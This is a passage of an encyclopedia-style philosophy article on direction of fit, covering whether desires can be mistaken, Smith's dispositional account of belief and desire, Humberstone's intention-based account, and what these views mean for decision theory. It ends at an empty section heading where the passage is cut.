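# Direction of fit: whether desires can be accurate or inaccurate, and what follows for decision theory

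## Belief, desire and two ways of matching the world

Direction of fit is a supposed contrast between two kinds of mental state. A belief should match the world. If someone believes that the shop is open when it has closed, the belief needs correcting. Desire seems to work the other way round. Someone who wants the shop to be open when it has closed has made no error about the shop, and if anything should change, it is the shop's hours. Philosophers of mind use the contrast to sort mental states, philosophers of language use it to sort utterances, and moral philosophers use it to argue that no belief could move a person to act without a desire. The contrast also seems to imply that a desire, unlike a belief, cannot be mistaken. This matters outside the philosophy of mind because decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, bases its account of what people should do on their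 beliefs and desires.

### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them, but they relate to the shopping differently, which becomes clear when a list and the shopping disagree. Suppose butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine. Then, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and he could hardly correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word would correct it.

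Anscombe holds that the shopper's list bears the same relation to what he does whether his wife wrote it as an order or he wrote it to express his own intention. She adds the condition that the mismatch between list and purchases must by itself be the mistake. A man who changes his mind in the shop and buys margarine on purpose has departed from his list, but he has not made a mistake.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Anscombe's example within her account of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing themselves, and treats "direction of fit" as a later name. She was not trying to classify mental states. J. L. Austin had used the phrase in 1953, but for a somewhat different distinction, as Frost notes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012). John Searle joined the phrase to the example in *A Taxonomy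 of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), which classifies the things people do in speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. In his version, the list reads beans, butter, bacon and bread, and the man brings home pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct a mistake by erasing a word on his list, but the shopper cannot. Searle concluded that assertions and descriptions have a word-to-world direction of fit, while requests, commands and promises have a world-to-word direction.

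The same classification also sorts speech acts by the state of mind the speaker expresses. Someone who asserts something expresses a belief, someone who promises expresses an intention, and someone who orders or requests something expresses a desire that the hearer do it. Once orders are assigned a direction of fit, it is natural to assign the same direction to the desires they express.

Mark Platts stated the contrast for belief and desire in 1979, in a passage that later writers have often quoted. He did not endorse it, as Sobel and Copp point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). In the passage, beliefs aim at the true, falsity is a decisive failing in them, and people should discard the false ones. Desires aim at realisation, and a desire is not defective merely because the world does not yet contain its object: "the world, crudely, should be changed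 to fit our desires, not vice versa". According to Frost, Platts suspected that every desire contains some belief, so that no desire would fall purely on one side of the contrast.

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle explained direction of fit in terms of whether the mental state or the world is responsible for fitting the other. If a belief is wrong, the belief is at fault, and the believer can fix the mismatch by changing it. If a desire is unfulfilled or an intention is not carried out, the fault lies, "so to speak", with the world, and changing the desire or intention does not fix the mismatch in that way. Searle illustrated the two directions with Cinderella, who takes her foot as given when she buys shoes and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot to fit it.

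Both writers hedge at the same point, Platts with "crudely" and Searle with "so to speak". It is clear what is wrong with a false belief, but much less clear that anything is wrong with the world when people do not get what they want. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, presses this difficulty with an example. One person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to rain tomorrow, and the day is dry. In both cases the world has not turned out as the person had in mind. Searle would blame the believer for the first mismatch and the world for the second, but this only restates the difference that needed explaining. It correctly describes how sensible people react when they find out, since the believer gives up the belief and the other person may simply be disappointed, but it does not explain why they react differently.

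Anscombe's example concerns orders and intentions. Platts and Searle substituted desires, and Frost objects that her real comparison was between beliefs and performances. The substitution matters because a desire can go unfulfilled without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a man wants butter but settles on margarine because it is cheaper. He leaves the shop with an unfulfilled desire, but he has made no mistake. If he had *intended* to buy butter and picked up margarine, there would be a mistake in what he did. Kissine sets out another difference between desires and intentions, which he finds in Searle. A desire for a glass of water is satisfied however the water arrives, but an intention to raise one's arm is not satisfied if somebody else lifts the arm with a rope and pulley. The shopping list example therefore makes clear what it is to make a mistake in carrying out an intention. It does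 not cover desires that nobody has yet decided to act on, so it does not show that those desires cannot be mistaken.

### Hume on the passions

The idea that desires cannot be mistaken is much older than the shopping list example. Sobel and Copp describe direction of fit as the most influential modern version of a claim David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason and passion, his word for desires and emotions together, can never really conflict. He says a passion is "an original existence" and has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of anything else. Being angry, like being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall, is a condition that refers to nothing beyond itself. On Hume's account, something conflicts with truth only when an idea, considered as a copy, disagrees with the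 object it represents. Passions copy nothing, so they cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to ..." to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to knowingly prefer a smaller good to a greater one.

Hume allows that a passion may be called unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or a person acting on it may choose means that will not bring about the end. In his example, I want a fruit because I think it will taste excellent, but once you convince me that it will not, my longing ceases. Even here, Hume insists, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable and not the passion. Someone could fairly ask why the longing is not at fault too, since it existed only because of the false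 belief and vanished with it. Hume's answer depends entirely on the premise that a passion represents nothing and so cannot itself be mistaken.

Taken literally, that premise is hard to accept. People are angry with someone about something, and what they want is usually quite specific. Modern writers on direction of fit mostly give up this part of Hume. They treat a desire as a desire *that p*, where *p* is a proposition that could also be the content of a belief. For example, one person can believe that there will be a picnic while another wants there to be one. Writers who accept this can no longer argue, as Hume did, that desires cannot be mistaken because they represent nothing. But a defender of his conclusion can still say that someone who wants a picnic does not thereby represent it as something that is going to happen.

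In the introduction to *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list the usual contrast, that beliefs aim at truth and desires at satisfaction, among several "dogmas" that philosophers take for granted. The chief dogma, they say, is that to desire something is only to be inclined to bring it about. They contrast this with a tradition, going back at least to Aristotle, which holds that to desire something is to evaluate it favourably. If that tradition is right, a desire involves an evaluation that could be wrong.

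### Four questions about one desire

It is easy to run several questions together at this point. About a person who desires that *p*, one can ask:

1. Is the desire satisfied? That is, is *p* true, or does it become true?
2. Is the desire accurate? That is, does it represent something as being so, and is that thing so?
3. Is the desire correct by some other standard, one that belongs to desires as truth belongs to beliefs?
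4. Is the desire rational to have, given the person's evidence and the other things that the person wants?

Suppose that on Friday evening Ruth wants to have a picnic with her friends the next day. The forecast is good, but it rains all Saturday.

Whether Ruth's desire for a picnic is satisfied depends only on whether the picnic takes place. If she and her friends go to the park and eat their sandwiches under a dripping tree, her desire is satisfied, however miserable they are. Satisfaction in this sense is a relation between what a person wants and what happens, and it doesn't require a feeling of contentment. It is also different from truth. Sobel and Copp remark that desires can't be true, although they can be satisfied or unsatisfied. They add that anyone who uses this difference to explain what separates belief from desire has assumed what needed explaining.

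Whether Ruth's desire was accurate is harder to settle. Her *belief* that Saturday would be dry was certainly inaccurate. But in wanting a picnic she did not assume that there would be one, and if a desire represents nothing as being so, it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. If wanting a picnic is partly representing it as good, then Ruth's desire was inaccurate, because a picnic in that weather was not good. It would have been just as inaccurate if she had stayed at home and the desire had gone unsatisfied.

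Someone who thinks that desires represent nothing might still feel, without contradiction, that Ruth's desire for a picnic had gone wrong somehow. A recipe can be bad even though it doesn't represent anything as being the case. Ruth wanted a picnic because she wanted a pleasant afternoon with her friends, but in the circumstances the picnic would not have given her one, and an afternoon at the cinema would have. If the standard for such a desire is that its object should serve what the person cares about, hers did not meet it. Other standards are possible, such as goodness, and a desire can meet one standard and fail another.

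Ruth's desire on Friday was rational. She had a good forecast and no reason to doubt it, so her desire was like a well-supported belief that happens to be false. In the reverse case, the forecast is for storms and Ruth believes it. She hates getting wet more than she likes picnics, but she sets her heart on the picnic anyway. Saturday turns out sunny, and the picnic gives her the afternoon she was hoping for, but it still made no sense to want it on Friday.

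Platts's formula concerns the first question. A desire is not defective just because it is unsatisfied, and nobody need dispute this. Ruth's case suggests that a satisfied desire can still be defective.

### Desire in the theory of choice

Ruth wanted the picnic for the sake of something else. An *instrumental* desire is a desire for something because of what it would bring about, and an *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something in itself. A person can want something instrumentally while being intrinsically averse to it. Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, gives the example of a diaphragm massage, in which a physiotherapist works deep into tight muscles and causes real pain. Hardly anyone wants that pain for itself, but people pay for the massage because it helps their posture, sport and health. If these benefits outweigh the pain, the massage is instrumentally desirable.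 Hume drew much the same distinction. He held that willing an action as a means is "only secondary", and that a person becomes indifferent to the action on discovering that it will not have the effect. Instrumental desires can obviously involve error, because they depend on beliefs about causes and effects, but it is less obvious how intrinsic desires could.

Decision theorists put numbers on both belief and desire. The number for belief is a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. On Friday Ruth's credence that Saturday will be dry is 0.8, so if she is coherent, her credence that it will not be dry is 0.2. The natural standard for a credence is the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. In Williams's formulation, a credence is perfectly accurate when it equals the truth value. Accuracy of this sort comes in degrees. It rained on Saturday,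 so Ruth's credence was off by 0.8, while a friend's credence of 0.3 that it would be dry was off by 0.3.

Decision theory represents desire with a *utility*, a number for how strongly a person favours an outcome. Suppose Ruth's utility is 10 for a dry picnic, 0 for a wet one and 5 for an afternoon at home in any weather. Only the relative spacing of these numbers is meaningful. Home is halfway between the two picnics, so Ruth would gain as much by going from a wet picnic to an afternoon at home as by going from home to a dry picnic. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the 0 does not mean that she is indifferent to getting soaked.

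*Expected utility* combines the two. To find it for an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that the option would lead to that outcome, and add up the results. Ruth's decision has no effect on the weather, so the sums are short:

Picnic: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Home: (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 5) = 5

According to the standard theory, Ruth should choose the option with the higher expected utility, so she should plan the picnic. She should prefer it as long as her credence in a dry day stays above 0.5, where the two options have equal expected utility.

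The picnic turned out to be worth 0 to Ruth, and an afternoon at home would have been worth 5. That does not show that she reasoned badly, since expected utility measures how good an option is in the light of her credences, not how well it turns out. But the picnic's expected utility of 8 can also be read as how strongly Ruth ought, on Friday, to want it. Her credence was 0.8 and the truth value was 0, so it is natural to call the credence inaccurate. Her desire had a strength of 8 and the picnic was worth 0, so one might likewise say that the desire was off by 8 units. Williams proposes something very like this. If desires answer to no standard, the proposal is confused, because there was never anything for the strength of the desire to be close to or far from.

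This dispute matters for decision theory. Lauria and Deonna observe that the main economic models of decision making rely on the division of the mind into states that represent the world and states that move people to change it. If desires have no standard of their own, a theory of rational choice can require only that a person's desires *cohere* with one another and with the person's credences. Suppose that Ruth has the numbers above and still prefers to stay at home. She is incoherent, but the theory does not determine what she should change. She could change her preference and favour the picnic. She could lower her utility for a dry picnic from 10 to 6, which reduces the expected utility of the picnic to 4.8 and makes staying at home the coherent choice. Or she could lower her credence in a dry day to 0.4, which reduces the picnic's expected utility to 4. This last change is objectionable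 because her credence is supposed to match the weather, and she has no new evidence about the weather. The same kind of objection applies to changing her utility only if desires are also supposed to match something.

Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger is an extreme case. The man can assign a higher utility to the end of the world than to a scratch, and choose accordingly, without making any error in calculating expected utility. A man who is nearly certain that the world will end on Tuesday may also have perfectly coherent credences, but if the world still exists on Wednesday, we can tell him that his credence was inaccurate. No event would show that the first man's utilities were inaccurate in this way.

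Without a standard of accuracy for desires, it would also be unclear why coherence is worth having. For credences, philosophers can explain this by appealing to accuracy. Williams cites a known result that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences would have been closer to the truth whatever the world turned out to be like. Nobody can give a parallel argument for fitting desires for means to desires for ends without first saying what makes a desire more or less accurate. Williams suggests that a person's intrinsic desires, together with the facts, set the standard for the instrumental ones. By this standard, Ruth's wish for a picnic would be at fault, but the preference of the man with the finger would not, provided that he really does care about his finger more than the world for its own sake. Finding fault with his preference would require a kind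 of value that does not depend on what he cares about. Williams's argument is compatible with such a value but does not require it.

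## Smith's account: how beliefs and desires react to contrary evidence

Anscombe, Platts and Searle all explained the contrast between belief and desire with words like "mistake", "fault" and "should". Michael Smith tried to explain it without them in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and refined his account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, the two states differ in how they respond to contrary evidence. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure when the person has that perception, and it disposes them to bring it about that *p*.

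Suppose Ruth believes there is bread in the cupboard and also wants there to be. She opens the door and sees an empty shelf. She immediately stops believing there is bread there, but she still wants there to be, so she goes to the shop.

Smith describes this as a difference in *functional role*, the pattern of causes and effects typical of a state. The role depends on what *would* happen to the state if the person had the perception, so Ruth's belief about the bread is a belief even if she never opens the cupboard. He introduced the account with the words "very roughly, and simplifying somewhat" and offered it as only part of the difference. Sobel and Copp, who reject the account, grant that it captures well what Hume's modern followers had in mind.

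### Why a perception and not a belief

Smith needs to mention perceptions because facts alone do not change beliefs. If Ruth's flatmate eats the last of the bread while Ruth is out, her belief that there is bread becomes false, but she keeps it until she finds out. Smith cannot describe her finding out as coming to believe that there is no bread, because he wants to explain what a belief is, and an explanation that already mentions beliefs would be circular.

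In 1987 Smith wrote of "a perception that not p" (quoted in Bromwich 2009, *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*), and in his 1994 book this became "a perception with the content that not p". Sobel and Copp see a reason for the clumsier phrase. To say that a driver perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet. But she can have a perception with the *content* that the road is wet without believing it, for example if she takes what she sees for an illusion. The longer phrase lets Smith describe how the world appears to a person without assuming that she has formed a belief.

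### From direction of fit to the Humean theory

Smith used the account to defend the *Humean theory of motivation*, which holds that action always requires both a belief and a desire, and that the two are distinct states. The theory began with the thought that a belief alone will not move anyone to act. Holton notes in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that it developed into the claim that nobody acts without a desire.

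For Smith, a motivating reason to do something consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that doing the thing would produce it. For example, Ruth's reason for going to the shop is her desire for bread and her belief that she will get some if she goes. Humeans accept that a belief can lead very quickly to action. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of someone who learns that the building is on fire and immediately calls the fire service, warns other people and leaves. A Humean will say that this person also wants to stay alive, and that someone without that desire could have the same belief and stay put.

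Moral philosophers care about the theory because many think that a sincere moral judgment necessarily motivates the person who makes it, at least to some degree. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still takes the field's central problem to be the apparent conflict among this idea, the objectivity of morality and Hume's view of motivation. If judging that one ought to give to famine relief is forming a belief about an objective matter, and no belief motivates without a separate desire, it is hard to see how the judgment could guarantee any motivation.

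Smith's argument for the Humean theory goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason to act has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. The only states that the world must fit are desires.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason to act has a desire.

Platts objected to step 3 because hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. Smith thought this a minor point, replying that a Humean can widen the category from desires to all "pro-attitudes", including hopes and wishes, without giving up anything important (reported in Fileva 2021, *A State of Besire*).

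Step 3 has a larger gap. Even if every goal is a state that the world must fit, some *beliefs* might be states of that kind too. Philosophers call a single state that is both belief-like and desire-like a *besire*, a word that Fileva credits to J. E. J. Altham. A woman's conviction that she ought to give to famine relief might be an example, if it moves her to give and she would abandon it given good reasons against it. Smith replied that the idea of such a state is "just plain incoherent". On his definitions, no state could be both, because a belief-like state tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*, while a desire-like state tends to endure under that perception.

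### Could one state be both?

On Smith's account, a desire that *p* endures when the person perceives that not-*p*, and it also disposes her to bring *p* about. The contradiction depends only on the first disposition, since a state cannot both endure and disappear under the same perception. But Smith's definitions allow a state that disappears when the person perceives that not-*p* and, while it lasts, disposes her to bring *p* about. It would not persist as ordinary desires do, but it would be a belief that motivates, which is all Smith's opponents need.

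Smith could answer that persistence and motivation belong together, because people usually act on a desire after noticing that it is unsatisfied. Ruth goes out for bread because she has seen the empty shelf, and a state that vanished when she saw the shelf would not get her to the shop. This answer works for Ruth's desire, but it works less well for states about the future. A runner may keep going in a marathon because she is convinced that she will finish. At the thirtieth kilometre, nothing she perceives has the content that she will not finish, so her conviction persists. A Humean will say that she must also *want* to finish, and perhaps she must, but Smith's definitions do not establish this.

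Fileva argues that besires do exist, and that hope is one. In her example, Brown expects a raise until his boss tells him that he will not get one. He then stops believing that the raise is coming, but he may keep hoping that she will change her mind until he sees his next salary cheque. Hope therefore survives strong contrary evidence, as desire does, but gives way to conclusive evidence, as belief does. Fileva also denies that hope is merely a belief combined with a desire. Vera and Alex both have lottery tickets, would like to win and think it unlikely, but only Alex hopes to win, keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw.

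Brown's case shows that a state can tend to survive some evidence and tend to give way to other evidence, but this is true of most beliefs. People reasonably keep a well-supported belief when they find weak evidence against it, and a confident person may keep one despite quite strong evidence. If surviving some contrary evidence is enough to make a state desire-like, many beliefs will count as desire-like, including beliefs that don't move anyone to act.

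Bromwich accepts that no state could have both directions of fit towards the same proposition, and she describes a besire with two contents. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. Until then, the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The proposition that evidence could refute differs from what the belief moves her to do, so Smith's contradiction does not arise.

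Even if a belief has some desire-like features, they may not enable it to motivate. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* raises the difficulty that only an attitude's "dominant" direction of fit is responsible for its character and function. The dominant direction of every belief seems to be the belief-like one, so no belief could motivate, whatever other features it had. The paper nevertheless defends the view that moral attitudes can have two genuine directions of fit.

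Smith also argued that even if besires are coherent, moral beliefs are not besires. If they were, nobody could lose the desire-like part and keep the belief-like part. Yet he takes it to be a commonplace that depression can remove a person's motivation and leave her evaluative outlook intact. Bromwich objects that we only observe depressed people *saying* that they hold the same moral views as before. Clinical studies find that depression also distorts thinking, so the belief itself may have changed.

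The studies Bromwich cites concern irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of oneself, one's surroundings and one's future. They do not show that a depressed man who says he ought to visit his mother no longer really believes it. But she is right that Smith asserts his interpretation of these cases without arguing for it. He is also relying here on claims about what depressed people are like, rather than on the definition of direction of fit.

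Mary Coleman argued in 2008 that the fundamental weakness of Smith's defence is that no single conception of direction of fit works at every stage. The four steps support her claim. Suppose that a desire-like state is one that disposes a person to bring *p* about. Then it is easy to accept that goals are desire-like, but some beliefs may be too. Suppose instead that a desire-like state is one that endures when the person perceives that not-*p*. This excludes beliefs, but its connection to goals is no longer clear. A man can go on imagining that he is on a beach while he looks out at the rain, without having the goal of getting to one. Requiring both features does not help, because Smith would then have to show that whatever moves people to act always has both, and the runner's conviction seems to have only one.

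### The driver, the believer and the fan

Sobel and Copp begin with the perception that is meant to remove the belief. They call it the *introduced state* and argue that Smith faces a dilemma. His account is circular if this state is or involves a belief, and it gives the wrong results if the state is a mere appearance, because people often disregard appearances. For example, an experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles on the road ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

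They add some less ordinary cases. Fred sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it will not rain. Nicole grants that the evil in the world makes it appear that God does not exist, but she goes on believing in God. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. By Smith's test, these people would not believe what they think they believe and would merely wish it were so. Sue, by contrast, says that she roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her desire that they win disappears as they begin to lose. By Smith's test, that desire would be a belief that they will win.

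Fred and Nicole may just be stubborn, and Smith says only that beliefs *tend* to go out of existence. Law considers what this could mean. The claim is better read as saying that every belief has the tendency but that something can interfere with it, just as sugar is soluble even though a lump will not dissolve in water already saturated with it. The claim cannot mean that most beliefs behave this way, because Smith is trying to say what makes something a belief, and something else would then have to make the exceptions beliefs.

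Law thinks this reading still fails for visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short lines added at their ends. A teacher who has drawn them with a metre stick still believes they are equal while she looks at them, and Law sees no reason to say that her belief has any tendency to disappear.

Smith could insist that the belief would have disappeared if she had not measured the lines, and that is probably true. But then another of her beliefs, that the lines only look unequal, interferes with the tendency. Smith would have to mention the person's beliefs to say when a perception drives out a belief, and his account would be circular after all. Jim's case is harder still. If he put two beans next to two beans and counted five, he would count them again, yet it is difficult to find anything that interferes with the tendency.

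Sobel and Copp argue that even if what Sue really wants is to be on the winning side, she can satisfy that wish only by actually wanting a particular team to win, and this is the desire that disappears. They also consider a test that Smith suggests for other problematic desires, which is whether the person would buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as the prize. The test does not suit Sue, because she wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and nobody can award that as a prize.

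Law gives a more serious example of desires that fade. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women rated their health better than Indian men did, although they were no healthier, and suggested that the women had grown content because they knew health care was less available to them. Law infers that their desire for good health care had gone out of existence. The ratings do not quite show this, since a woman can call her health good and still want to see a doctor. But people do stop wanting things when they see that they will never get them, and on Smith's account this looks like something that happens to beliefs.

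Sobel and Copp try two ways of repairing the account. The first is to require that the perception count as evidence that not-*p*. But it will affect the person's belief only if she takes it as evidence, which means judging that it counts against *p*, and that judgment is itself a belief. The second is to leave the nature of the introduced state open and count a state with the content that *p* as a belief if *some* state with the content that not-*p* tends to drive it out. This might work if beliefs and desires were the only attitudes, because people often have conflicting desires without losing either. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit Paris, and the intention was not a belief. Similarly, someone who becomes settled and content with never having seen Paris tends to lose the desire to see it.

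### Replies on Smith's behalf

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone did not think that circularity was a problem, because he did not read Smith as analyzing belief. Someone who only wants to describe how beliefs differ from desires may use the word "belief", just as a zoologist may mention horses when describing zebras. Sobel and Copp disagree with this reading, since Smith presents his view as an answer to the question of what a desire is. Humberstone's reading would also weaken the case for the Humean theory, because a description of how typical beliefs and typical desires differ does not rule out a state that is both, just as a description of horses and zebras does not rule out their interbreeding.

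Smith offers a way out in a footnote to *The Moral Problem*, where he recommends that philosophers stop talking about direction of fit, which he finds too loose, and talk directly about patterns of dispositions. He himself uses the phrase to mean "whole packages of dispositions constitutive of desiring and believing". An example of Bromwich's shows how such a package might work. Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are an endangered species of marine turtle. But she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, says she had no idea any marine turtles were dying out, and has no expectations about what an article on flatbacks will report. She lacks so many of the usual dispositions that it is hard to see in what sense she believes it. If she lacked only one, nobody would hesitate to say that she did. Fred's belief about the rain can therefore be a belief even though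 he keeps it when he sees black clouds, provided that he also leaves his umbrella at home and tells his friends not to worry.

Sobel and Copp think a theory along these lines could be right, but they point out that it would distinguish belief from desire by broad differences in their roles, and no longer by direction of fit alone. Smith would also lose his quick argument against besires. He would have to show that no package could include both the dispositions typical of belief and a disposition to act, and nothing about packages as such suggests this. Bromwich uses Margot to argue the opposite. She thinks all beliefs dispose people to act and can do so without a separate desire. A Humean can reply that Margot's nod would still depend on a wish to give her colleague an honest answer.

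*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, accepts that Smith's account is circular, because the state he introduces looks and functions like a belief. It advises Humeans to replace claims about what beliefs and desires tend to do with claims about what they ought to do, an approach others had already developed in detail. This would save the metaphor, but the contrast could not decide between Humeans and followers of Kant, because both could accept it. Kant, as Holton explains, thought that judging an action morally right could motivate a person by itself.

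Law argues that the appeal to norms would not exclude besires in any case. Norms about evidence determine whether a person ought to give up a belief, while prudence and morality determine whether she ought to keep a desire, depending on what it is a desire for. A single state could fall under both sets of norms. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. You ought to give up the belief because of the evidence and keep it because of the money. This belief is not a besire, since it does not move you to bring any pixies about. But it shows that a state can exist even when norms conflict over whether you ought to keep it, so such a conflict is not enough to make besires impossible.

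### Tendencies and mistakes

Smith's account does not settle whether a desire can be mistaken. He describes what tends to happen to a desire when a person perceives that it is unsatisfied, which does not imply any standard that the desire could fail to meet. Ink tends to stay on a shirt in the wash and mud tends to come off, but neither result is correct or incorrect. Likewise, even if beliefs tend to disappear when people see contrary evidence, it does not follow that Fred *ought* to change his mind about the rain. To criticise him, one has to add that beliefs should be true or should follow the evidence, and Smith set out to explain the difference between beliefs and desires without using "should".

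Smith does think that desires can be criticized. According to his 2024 paper, intrinsic desires are neither true nor false, but *The Moral Problem* treated them as faulty if they were not suitably general or did not form a coherent and unified set. The book also required that everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to criticism converge on the same intrinsic desires. Smith now thinks that this account was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Neither account depends on whether a desire persists when someone perceives that it is unsatisfied.

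## Accounts that rest on intentions or norms, from Humberstone to Gregory

Lloyd Humberstone wanted to keep the "should" that Smith had done without, and to explain where it comes from. In *Direction of Fit* (1992) he approved of Anscombe's talk of mistakes but complained, as Frost reports, that she had not explained the source of the norm. Humberstone found the source in people's intentions about their own beliefs and desires. He held that the direction of fit of a belief or desire consists in one of these *second-order* intentions. He also coined the names that many philosophers now use for the two directions, *thetic* for belief's and *telic* for desire's.

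### Two conditional intentions

In symbols, the two intentions are:

Thetic: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)

Telic: Intend (p / Wp)

*Bp* means that the person believes that *p*, *Wp* means that she wants it to be the case that *p*, ¬ means "not", and the slash means "given that". The first formula reads "she intends not to believe that *p*, given that *p* is false", and the second reads "she intends that *p* be the case, given that she wants it to be". Humberstone holds that these intentions are part of what makes a belief a belief and a desire a desire. If Ruth believes there is bread in the cupboard, she intends not to believe it if there is none. If she wants there to be bread in the cupboard, she intends that there be some.

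Ruth's thetic intention is only to avoid false beliefs about the cupboard. She need not also intend to believe every truth about it, such as how many crumbs are on the shelf.

The slash does not mean an ordinary "if". Suppose Humberstone had said that a believer intends it to be true that if she believes that *p*, then *p*. In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true, so Ruth could fulfil this intention in two ways. On finding the cupboard empty, she could give up her belief that there is bread in it, or she could keep the belief and buy a loaf to put on the shelf. Likewise, she could fulfil the intention that if she wants bread, there is bread, either by buying some or by ceasing to want it. Both intentions require only that the attitude and the world match, and she can produce a match by changing either one, so neither intention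 gives the attitude a direction of fit.

A conditional intention works differently because it takes its condition as given. Suppose Ruth intends to hold her picnic in the bandstand if it rains. If the day is dry, the intention doesn't apply, so she has neither carried it out nor failed to, just as a bet on a horse is void if the organisers call off the race. The thetic intention applies when *p* is false and, with that fact given, the only thing left for Ruth to change is her belief. The telic intention applies when she wants *p* and, with that desire given, the only thing left to change is whether *p*.

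Humberstone considered replacing "Intend" with "Desire" or "Value" in the thetic formula and rejected both. He argued that it might be wonderful for someone to believe something false, but the belief would still be mistaken. For example, a sick man might recover faster if he believed that his illness was mild. He might be glad to have this belief, and even want it, but if the illness is severe, he is wrong. Intentions may not avoid the difficulty either. The same man could hire a hypnotist to give him the belief, firmly intending to hold it whether or not it is true. If the hypnotist succeeds, the man has a false belief but lacks the intention that was supposed to make it a belief.

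Humberstone's formulas do not obviously rule out besires, the states that Smith called incoherent. Suppose a woman has a single state towards *p* that is both thetic and telic. She intends to give up the state if *p* is false, and she intends to make *p* true as long as she has the state. When she discovers that *p* is false, she has to choose between giving up the state and making *p* true. People often have conflicting plans, so it takes a further argument to show that nobody could have these two intentions.

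### Disowned desires, dogs and circularity

The telic formula makes wanting something too much like planning it. Frost gives the example of an unwelcome desire to murder someone out of mere curiosity. A man who is appalled to find this desire in himself does not intend to satisfy it, and he probably intends to make sure that he doesn't. Philosophers call him *alienated* from the desire. Humberstone's formula implies that he doesn't have the desire at all.

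Desires that nobody would disown raise the same problem. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, observes that it is natural to say that Pat wants to live forever but odd to say that Pat intends to. An indecisive person can want both to leave and to stay, but it is odd to say that he intends to do both. These differences would be hard to explain if every desire came with an intention to bring about its object.

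Humberstone saw the difficulty about alienation and replied that "intend" was the wrong word because it implies too much commitment, but he did not supply the right one. Frost calls the missing attitude a "humberstention" and doubts that it exists, since it would have to set a standard without being an intention, a desire or an evaluation. Treating the second-order attitude as a weaker inclination does not help, because a smoker who hates his craving for cigarettes may have no inclination towards smoking apart from the craving itself. In his case, the weaker attitude is either missing or the same as the original desire.

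Humberstone's account also has difficulty with animals and small children. A dog scratching at the sofa seems to believe that its ball is underneath. To believe this, on Humberstone's account, the dog would have to intend not to believe it if it is false, and it is hard to see how a dog could intend that without some notion of belief. A defender might reply that the dog's "intention" is only a disposition to stop looking under the sofa once it sees that the ball isn't there. But that is close to Smith's account of belief, and it would no longer explain where the norm comes from.

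Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the standard objection to Smith's. It is easy to think of believers who pose a problem for both. Suppose a woman is convinced that her son, missing at sea for a year, is alive. She leaves the coastguard's letters unopened and says that she will go on believing it whatever has happened to him. She does not seem to intend to give up the belief if he is dead. But she does believe that he is alive, and if he is dead, her belief is false. Humberstone could say that she has the intention deep down and that her hopes interfere with it. He would then need evidence for the intention beyond the fact that she has a belief.

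Frost thinks the most serious objection is that the account is circular. An intention is itself telic, since the world is supposed to fit it. Humberstone therefore uses one telic state to explain the thetic direction and another to explain the telic direction. He also lets *W* stand for intentions, so one instance of his second formula is that a person who intends that *p* intends that *p*, given that she intends it.

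Humberstone admitted the circularity and defended circular explanations against one version of the complaint, much as he had excused Smith's. Part of his proposal may survive if it is meant only to describe how beliefs differ from desires. Anyone who already understands intention learns something about belief from the thetic formula, whether or not the formula is true. The telic formula is much less informative, because it explains the desire-like direction in terms of intention, which already has that direction. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find out what is special about desire.

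Frost suggests a simple repair, replacing "Intend" with "Standard". A belief is then subject to the standard that one should not hold it if it is false, whether or not the believer has any intentions about it. This fits the mother and the dog, who can both be wrong without having opinions about their own beliefs. But the repair doesn't explain where the standard comes from. Humberstone would no longer have an answer to the question he began with, though Frost thinks he never had one.

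### Defining belief and desire by norms

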